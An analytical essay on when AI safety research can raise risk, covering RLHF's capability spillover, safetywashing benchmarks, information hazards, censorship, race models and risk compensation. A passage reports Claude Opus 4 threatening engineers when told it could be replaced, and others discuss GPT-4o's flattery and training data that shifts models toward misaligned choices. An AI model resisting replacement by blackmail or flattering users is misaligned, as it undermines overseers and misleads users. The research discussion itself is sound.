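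Safety staff at OpenAI seem to have played a large part in advancing AI capabilities. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, Dario Amodei said that they had scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for the safety method they wanted to try. Chris Olah added that the safety team had done some of this work to forecast AI trends, so that people would take safety seriously.

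Whether safety research does harm on balance depends on how much it speeds up AI, how soon someone else would have done it, and how much safety it adds. Suppose a method makes AI progress 2% faster, and another group would have found it 18 months later. By then AI is 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 months, or about 11 days, ahead of where it would have been. It gets no further ahead after that, because everyone would have had the method anyway. If the other group was only three months behind, AI ends up less than two days ahead.

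This correction for replaceability applies to the benefits too. If someone else would soon have published the method, the researcher deserves less credit for the safety it brings as well as less blame for the harm. The correction also assumes that releasing something early has no lasting effects, but a product that starts a race between companies may keep speeding up AI long after a rival would have matched it.

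### The dispute over RLHF

A language model trained only on internet text will continue whatever text it receives, helpfully or not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more like an assistant. People are shown pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

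Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step, because people can only reward answers they can judge. He hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue to help a person evaluate their answers. He defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Christiano defended the work partly by arguing that it improved safety. Researchers can argue for years about how RLHF will fail, but they learn more by building it and watching. More advanced methods also reuse its components, so someone had to get it working first. He thought the spillover into capabilities was small in comparison. Companies could get most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable enough. He guessed that his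 own work in those years had sped up AI progress by a fraction of one percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

He also argued that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have gone on underestimating AI and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed how good it was. He expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he thinks a delay before then is worth much less than it seems.

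*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture, replied to both arguments. It pointed out that few people do research at the frontier, and that before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a seemingly obvious idea could go unused for years. For example, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning, but the trick took a few years to become widely known. The same example counts against releasing capabilities early to avoid a later surprise, because once the trick was public, companies began training models to use it, which made the models considerably stronger.

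Conjecture added that small accelerations accumulate if every alignment researcher excuses their own. This limits the replaceability argument, because each of ten groups might truthfully say that the other nine would soon have developed the same method, even though it would have come much later if all ten had held back.

Its other argument, that an early step matters more because progress is exponential, is weaker. If capabilities double every year, a one-off improvement of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the improvement comes early or late. An early step has a larger effect only if it raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting investment.

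Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that this had happened. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, and he gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Habryka replied that he was counting everything companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on AI internally, which made the total $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that new products caused half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. He thought ChatGPT could easily account for 8% to 20% of that amount.

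Christiano had objected that if one product could explain so much of the investment in AI, the causes together would add up to far more than the total. He withdrew part of this objection after noticing that the squares of independent effects add, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. On Habryka's broad definition, $10 billion was a rise of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

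They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up advanced AI. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka assumed that a dollar attracted by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build advanced AI. Multiplying Christiano's range by that factor gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this assumption alone is enough to explain the gap. Habryka called it a guess with huge uncertainty. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between Microsoft and Google.

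Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and the two men disagreed more about RLHF's contribution. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's range implies that it sped up AI capabilities by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

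The best evidence on that point came from comparing two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. OpenAI had trained the earlier one to imitate answers that people rated highly, and the later one with full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was modest. A commenter who had tried conversing with the earlier model found ChatGPT much better. The comparison between the two models is imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed other things as well. Some researchers also count imitation of highly rated answers as a form of RLHF, in which case both models had it.

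In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as further evidence that companies could not sell a chatbot without the method. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka agreed this was plausible but still doubted it.

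Later events support Habryka's view that ChatGPT mattered a great deal. Nielsen (2025), a physicist and writer, writes in *ASI existential risk* that ChatGPT helped to start a race between companies, backed by enormous sums of money. He thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for the public, the media and governments to accept.

Even a large race might have begun almost as soon without ChatGPT. Christiano expected the public to discover what models could do by the time of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same race, ChatGPT started it at most about 15 weeks early. ChatGPT probably brought advanced AI forward by less than that, because part of AI progress didn't depend on the race. The top of Habryka's range therefore looks too high, unless OpenAI would have offered GPT-4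 only to developers. This limit doesn't apply to the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4.

### When an interpretability finding suggests a better design

Most language models are transformers, which compare each word in a text with every earlier word. This step, called attention, takes about four times as much computation when the text is twice as long. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows only slightly faster than the text's length. In 2022, however, they were clearly worse than transformers at language.

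Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) drew on this finding to improve state-space models. It studied a task called associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as a letter and a number, and must then give the number that goes with a certain letter. The paper used the work on induction heads to sketch how a transformer could solve this task, and introduced a state-space alternative called H3. One layer of H3 keeps track of the last few words, and another carries information across the whole text. Multiplying their outputs lets the model connect a word with something it read much earlier.

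*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, reports that H3 closed most of the gap between these models and attention in language modelling. However, H3 still processed every input by the same fixed rule, while later models such as Mamba can select what to remember depending on the input. H3's influence has therefore lasted mainly through the designs that built on it. The H3 project also produced faster software for running state-space models on AI chips, and the survey traces later software of this kind back to it.

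*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 would shorten the time to advanced AI by much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of it. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with capability gains before, but that as far as he knew, none had lasted as models grew. He didn't find this very reassuring, since a single lasting gain could have a large effect.

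Chan and Marius Hobbhahn had already examined the question in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that work on induction heads was a core motivation, and of no case where making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. Most progress in capabilities had come from broad ideas and trial and error. But they suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still too crude to be useful for anything. If so, spillover will grow as the tools become good enough to help with safety.

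Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing the most fundamental insights to a few trusted people first, and publishing safer work widely. They considered methods for detecting what a model has learned less risky than a new theory of how networks store information, and another example of a known kind of circuit hardly risky. They warned researchers not to become confident after a run of harmless publications, because a few findings will probably account for most of the impact.

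The colleagues they consulted disagreed. Richard Ngo favoured publishing almost everything. Stephen Casper noted that methods for making a network interpretable usually make it perform worse, which fits what Gao and colleagues later found with sparse models at OpenAI. Neel Nanda thought that avoiding all harm was an unrealistic standard, and that choosing good projects mattered more than deciding what to publish. Lucius Bushnaq was more worried, because he thought that reliably detecting deception might require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by hand. He thought anyone who understood networks that well could probably also make them much stronger.

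Another commenter on the case study thought the field was harmful on balance. They argued that any finding can help both capabilities and alignment research, but that more people work on capabilities and their problem is easier. This argument is inconclusive because the value of a finding also depends on what people could have done without it. Capabilities researchers already have many ways to improve a model, so one more may add little, whereas a method that worked could help alignment researchers a great deal because they have few.

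Interpretability has since been credited with more improvements to models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists H3, a later design called BASED, register tokens (spare slots in which image models can store intermediate results), and better ways of tracking word order that helped models handle long texts. Potts, a Stanford linguist, wrote the list for a meeting that Anthropic held with the interpretability company Goodfire. Most of his examples predate 2025, and he counts informal analysis by people trying to build better models, so the list overstates the spillover from safety research.

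Potts reported no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o began flattering users in the extreme, OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. The probes that Google put into Gemini in 2026 are a better example of interpretability helping safety. Even this useful, modest project had some spillover, because it made monitoring far cheaper and so lowered the cost of offering a powerful model to the public.

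### Benchmarks that reward capability

A researcher who wants to improve safety without improving capabilities needs a way to tell the two apart. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks can do this. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model an overall capability score, using the weighted sum of its benchmark scores that varied most between models, which captured 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

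| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
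| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely followed general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

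These correlations don't measure spillover. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but a method that raises those scores won't necessarily make a model better at mathematics. The correlations are better evidence of how much safety the research adds. If a property improves as models become more capable, it will probably improve without safety researchers' help, so their work on it has a smaller counterfactual effect. Researchers can isolate that effect by comparing versions of the same model with and without their method. Ren and colleagues agree in principle, but found that people tend to stop requiring such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

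A small change in how a safety test is scored can greatly change how strongly its results correlate with capability. In tests of whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, one common measure had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy and another had only 0.201. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found something similar when they asked 20 models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions were unsafe. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly identified. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so results from only a few models are unreliable.

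Other recent studies mostly find that capability and safety are only loosely related. The correlation was about 0.10 in *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models do dangerous things in areas such as cybersecurity. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.24 between general capability and its conditional safety score for eight models operating phones. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the safety score by 0.09. The exception is *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on long computer tasks and found that models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, at least when they didn't fail the task altogether.

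Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. If safety doesn't reliably improve as models get stronger, research that improves it directly is harder to replace, and some spillover into capabilities may be worth accepting.

### Is the spillover small?

Christiano's general argument for low spillover, which doesn't depend on the details of RLHF, is that safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to make models more capable. Suppose they make up 2% of AI researchers, and their work does a tenth as much for capabilities as deliberate capabilities work. They would then contribute about 0.2% of progress, or roughly a week over ten years, before correcting for progress others would have made anyway. These figures are invented, but they would have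 to be large underestimates for ordinary safety research to affect the pace of AI much.

This estimate is more reliable for a typical project than for the whole field. It leaves out the rare method that changes what companies can sell, and it counts safety staff who train frontier models as if they were doing ordinary safety research. Christiano thought that safety-minded people helping to train language models was a better argument for net harm than RLHF was. Nielsen argues more broadly that alignment work speeds up dangerous AI by making it acceptable to customers and governments. If he is right, the most successful methods will tend to have the most spillover.

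Research that speeds up AI by several weeks can still do more good than harm if it improves safety enough. Suppose an extra year to prepare would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 16 weeks would then raise that chance by about 0.3 points, and losing one week would raise it by about 0.02. RLHF did more good than harm if it lowered the chance by more than its speed-up raised it, for example by letting researchers start sooner on the problems it leaves unsolved. Nobody has measured this benefit, and it could plausibly be larger or smaller than the harm.

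The balance is easier to judge in fields where a result has little commercial use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance. The paper compares four areas of safety research by the risks of working with a rival country, including the risk of advancing that country's capabilities. It rates research on ways to verify what AI developers are doing as one of the most suitable areas for cooperation.

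## When does a safety finding become dangerous to publish?

A safety finding can do harm even if no company uses it to build a stronger model. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) surveys the ways spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it.

### Data, ideas and attention

Three of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue matter most for safety research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without being given the details. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough, as when the first nuclear bomb showed other countries that building one was possible.

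An attention hazard comes from pointing to a danger that is already public knowledge. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and must work out which are most promising, so a careful list of society's worst weaknesses saves them time. The fact that a danger is already public is therefore a weaker defense for publishing than it sounds, although the hundredth article about a famous danger probably adds little risk.

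Suppose a team tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. Its examples could be a data hazard, and a general weakness it discovers could be an idea hazard. If the team publishes only a ranking of the models, it avoids both hazards but still tells attackers which model to try first.

Bostrom did not estimate how common or serious such harms are. He hoped that studying a danger usually reduces it, but thought even research on threats to humanity's survival might do more harm than good.

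### Waiting keeps a choice open

Researchers can't undo publication, so waiting to check a result can be better than publishing it now, even when publishing now has positive expected value. Suppose publication has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a year of private checking would reveal whether the result is harmful, the researcher could publish only in the good case. Even if the delay reduced the benefit by a quarter, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.

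The advantage comes entirely from what the researcher learns during the year. If they learned nothing, they would face the same gamble with a smaller benefit, and publishing would be worth 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.

Secrets also leak, and an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who quietly delays a paper therefore runs less risk than one who announces that a result is too dangerous to share.

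### When publication helps defenders more

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker about a flaw and then publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether those arguments apply to AI.

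Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, a good defense exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

These conditions often hold for a software flaw. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, and programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which many computers install automatically. The conditions don't hold for a finding that would help someone produce a virus that has no vaccine, because few attackers could have made the discovery alone and defenders can do little with it.

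The table uses invented figures for two such cases, in which an attack does 100 units of damage if nobody has prepared for it. It assumes that defenders can prepare only if researchers disclose the finding.

| | Software flaw | Virus without a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack without publication | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of an attack after publication | 100% | 10% |
| Share of the damage that defenders prevent after publication | 95% | 5% |
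| Expected damage without publication | 40 | 2 |
| Expected damage after publication | 5 | 9.5 |

Publishing the software flaw is the better choice even though it makes an attack certain, provided the patch arrives in time. If defenders prevented less than 60% of the damage, publishing it would also make things worse.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is usually harder to defend against than a software flaw, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and software that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

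Safety findings differ in how easily the weaknesses they reveal can be fixed. If researchers find a weakness in the filter on a company's chatbot, the company can fix it for every user at once. But if the weakness is in a model that people have already downloaded, nobody can make them all replace their copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the problem Conjecture described, in which every group excuses itself by pointing to the others. But it can overstate how much one researcher achieves by holding back if other groups publish anyway.

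The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science. Those benefits may still justify publishing a paper that makes misuse somewhat easier.

### Methods that a censor can use

Some safety methods are dangerous because of who controls the AI system. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that methods for making models refuse harmful requests can also suppress legitimate speech. The paper won the outstanding position paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference (LMU, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

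Alignment methods don't determine whose intentions a system will follow. A developer can filter the text a model learns from, train it to refuse certain questions, and add instructions or filters when people use it. All of these work on political topics as well as on bomb-making, so a more accurate safety filter is also a more accurate tool for censorship.

Ball and Hackemann give examples of each method. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. After Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, it began to promote his political views, apparently because of changes to its written instructions.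 Censorship can also spread by accident. Western models omit some information when prompted in simplified Chinese, because the available training text reflects years of state control.

These examples are good evidence that powerful people use alignment methods for censorship, but weaker evidence that safety research made the censorship much worse. Anyone who controls a chatbot can rewrite its instructions without new research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can also ban a model. The argument is stronger for research that makes filtering cheaper or more precise. For example, Google built its Gemini probes to catch cyberattacks, but someone could train a similar classifier to flag political dissent.

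Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned models already hurt people and could do far more damage as they act with less supervision. They want developers to disclose their alignment methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure laws can't bind some developers, and some governments are themselves the censors, so they also want standard tests for censorship and political bias that outsiders can run without the developer's help. They also propose encouraging competition between models, teaching users to recognize manipulation, and discussing misuse more candidly in research papers.

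The tests and the competition would mainly help people who are free to switch models, and would do much less for people in a country that allows only approved ones.

### Safety writing as training data

Language models learn from internet text that includes a great deal of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that this writing teaches models how an AI is expected to behave. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raised this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Turner still called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

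*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training small language models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

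The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They based some scenarios on articles and similar material about AI safety and others on a textbook. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

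| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect in scenarios they resembled and none in others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed general discussion and science fiction along with safety research, so the result doesn't show how much the safety research contributed.

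Tice and colleagues next trained all the models to be assistants. After this, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a more lasting effect. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

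These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so a score of 45% doesn't mean the model would misbehave nearly half the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers added about 340 million tokens (words or word fragments) of examples of either good or bad behaviour, then trained the model to reason, without any safety training. The examples still made a difference on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though a smaller one. Good and bad examples led to similar results on most other chat tests, and the results did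 not differ significantly on average when the model was tested as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on examples of bad behaviour did better.

Anthropic has stronger evidence that stories can matter. In tests, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's safety training had covered mostly conversations. The company's researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from the text it was first trained on when it could take actions in unfamiliar situations. A related model behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

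Training on stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents about how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing bad ones, so their experiments don't prove that the bad ones caused the blackmail.

Later training can also undo what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. They then gave it practice examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the practice examples were changed to favor profit, it followed the charter only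 13% of the time. A small amount of later training might override harmful expectations learned from documents just as easily, but the experiment used an invented trading task.

None of this gives an individual researcher much reason to avoid writing about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues added over 5 billion tokens about bad behaviour to the training data and raised the misalignment rate by at most 6 percentage points. A 5,000-token essay is about a millionth of that amount. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar point, and adds that companies could filter their training data if the problem turned out to be serious. Filtering seems far more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the danger.

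### Letting rivals know how close they are

A safety test can reveal how capable a developer's model is, and rivals may respond by taking more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a mathematical model of states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state can improve its chance of winning by putting less effort into safety, but a disaster would harm them all.

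The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. One standard way to express this, used here as an illustration, gives a competitor with performance x against a rival with performance y a chance of winning equal to

xᵈ / (xᵈ + yᵈ)

where d is the decisiveness. If d is 0, both have a 50% chance whatever they do. A competitor who is 10% ahead has a 52% chance if d is 1, a 72% chance if d is 10, and a 99% chance if d is 50. Cutting corners to gain that 10% is hardly worth the danger when d is 1, but very tempting when d is 50.

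When competitors learn each other's capabilities, those who are far apart have less reason to take risks, because a little extra effort won't change who wins, but those who are close may cut back sharply on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than each competitor knowing only its own, except in a highly decisive race, where it is more dangerous.

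In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public knowledge made races more dangerous. But that model assumed that the more capable competitor always wins, which is the most decisive race possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in a summary of their own work that technological development usually involves some luck, and tentatively conclude that openness about capabilities helps at least in the early, uncertain stages. They also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

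Nobody has measured how decisive the race to build advanced AI is, so a developer can't use the model to decide whether to publish a particular test result. The model does suggest treating capability measurements differently from safety methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend sharing safety knowledge with the leading competitor when the race's eventual losers could also cause a disaster. A developer with good reason to keep its test scores private could still share that knowledge.

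## How can a mistaken safety claim raise risk?

Sharing a safety method can do harm if the method works less well than people think. Suppose tests suggest a new method makes a model much safer. The developer and regulators trust the result, so the developer releases the model sooner or to more people. Any faults the tests missed can then do more damage, because more people depend on the model and fewer are watching for problems.

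For example, suppose that without the method a company has a 20% chance of deploying a system, and a deployed system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The method lowers the chance that a deployed system causes a disaster to 6%, but everyone believes that chance is now 2%, so the chance of deployment rises to 60%. People think the total risk has fallen to 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2%, but it has actually risen to 0.6 × 0.06 = 3.6%.

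The method makes any given deployment 40% less dangerous, but deployment is now three times as likely. To keep total risk the same, the method would have had to cut the danger to a third of its original level, or about 3.3%. If the chance of deployment goes from d₀ to d₁ and the danger of a deployed system goes from r₀ to r₁, total risk rises whenever d₁/d₀ is greater than r₀/r₁. With the danger at 6%, total risk rises once the chance of deployment passes 33%.

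An accurate claim about the same method might have been harmless. If a company that knew the true figure had a 30% chance of deploying, the total risk would be 1.8%, slightly less than without the method. These totals count only disasters, not the good that a deployed system may do, which could be substantial.

*When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum essay that describes this mechanism, suggests that the danger is smaller if safety failures are continuous, because small failures could reveal the mistake before a large one happens.

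### Taking more risk without any mistake

Total risk can rise even when everyone knows how well a method works. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, a response called risk compensation. *notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI with a model of a single company.

The company chooses a level of capability C, measured by how much the company benefits from it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that other people have done. The company maximizes

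e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The table takes k to be 1 and adds a version in which the company can't raise C above 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
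| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

Safety work makes a catastrophe more likely as long as the company can respond by adding capability. The company still prefers this outcome because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety, but people who share the danger and not the benefit are worse off. Once the company can't add more capability, further safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Nobody would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements led to more people flying and more crashes, while later ones made each flight much safer.

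False assurance makes the problem worse. If the company always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. When S is 2, it picks a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61% to 22%.

The result depends on safety concerns holding the company back considerably. One commenter doubted that they were holding AI companies back this much. If companies would proceed at full speed anyway, they have no caution to give up in compensation for safety work, so the work simply helps. The essay's author mostly agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more as systems became more powerful. The author also thinks that compensation is usually only partial, and notes that many studies have found little or none. The model shows that safety work can backfire completely, but gives little reason to expect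 this in a typical case.

### Safety improvements in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how hostile the rivals are.

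In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off unless it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well, and the two use only the weaker version if they draw level. An improvement that lowers the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Below 17%, any further improvement helps, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

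Nobody in this model is mistaken about the danger. The result depends on states preferring defeat to a disaster, and on the initial danger being high enough to make them hold back. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available. The percentages come from figures chosen for illustration. More hostile rivals are less willing to hold back, so safety improvements are more likely to help them.

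*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two competing firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially, or concentrate on making less powerful versions of the technology safer. This qualifies the advice from Emery-Xu and colleagues to share safety knowledge with a leading competitor. A small safety improvement could tempt a leader who was holding back to deploy, though it would help one who was going to deploy anyway.

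### If only careful companies slow down

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, another forum essay, argues that safety research can do harm by putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Without regulation, it argues, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend than reckless ones will, and this will slow them down. Companies that get ahead then extend their lead because their better models attract investment and help with research. A reckless company is then more likely to build the most dangerous systems.

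Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 4% if the cautious one wins and 12% if the reckless one wins. The total risk is 8%. New safety tests halve the cautious company's risk to 2% but slow it down, which cuts its chance of winning to 30%. The total risk rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%. The tests would have reduced the total risk if the cautious company had kept more than a 40% chance of winning.

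They would also have reduced the total, to 7.6%, if the reckless company had adopted just enough of the research to lower its own figure from 12% to 10%. The essay's author accepts that partial adoption is possible but expects financial pressure to limit it.

The author calls the premise that caution slows a company down perhaps the weakest. The main example is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. This shows that caution can lose a company business, but it is little evidence of what adopting a research finding would cost. Some safety research makes caution cheaper, as the Gemini probes did. Under this argument, research that helps a careful company compete could even reduce risk, although someone worried about the overall pace of AI would consider the same research harmful spillover.

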